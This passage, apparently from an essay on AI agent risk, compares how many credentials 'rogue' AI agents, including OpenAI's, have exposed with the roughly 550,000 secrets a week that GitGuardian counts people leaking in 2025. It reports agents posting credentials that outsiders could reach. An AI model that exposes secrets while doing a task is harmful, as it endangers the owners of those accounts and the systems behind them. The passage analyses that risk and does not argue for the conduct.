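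Rogue agents have exposed far fewer credentials by comparison. OpenAI's agents posted at most a few dozen that outsiders might have reached, and people had already exposed many of those. GitGuardian's count for 2025 averages about 550,000 new secrets a week. If only one in a hundred worked and was useful to an agent, that would still be 5,500 a week. Matching that number would take 2,750 rogue agents, each exposing two usable credentials a week.
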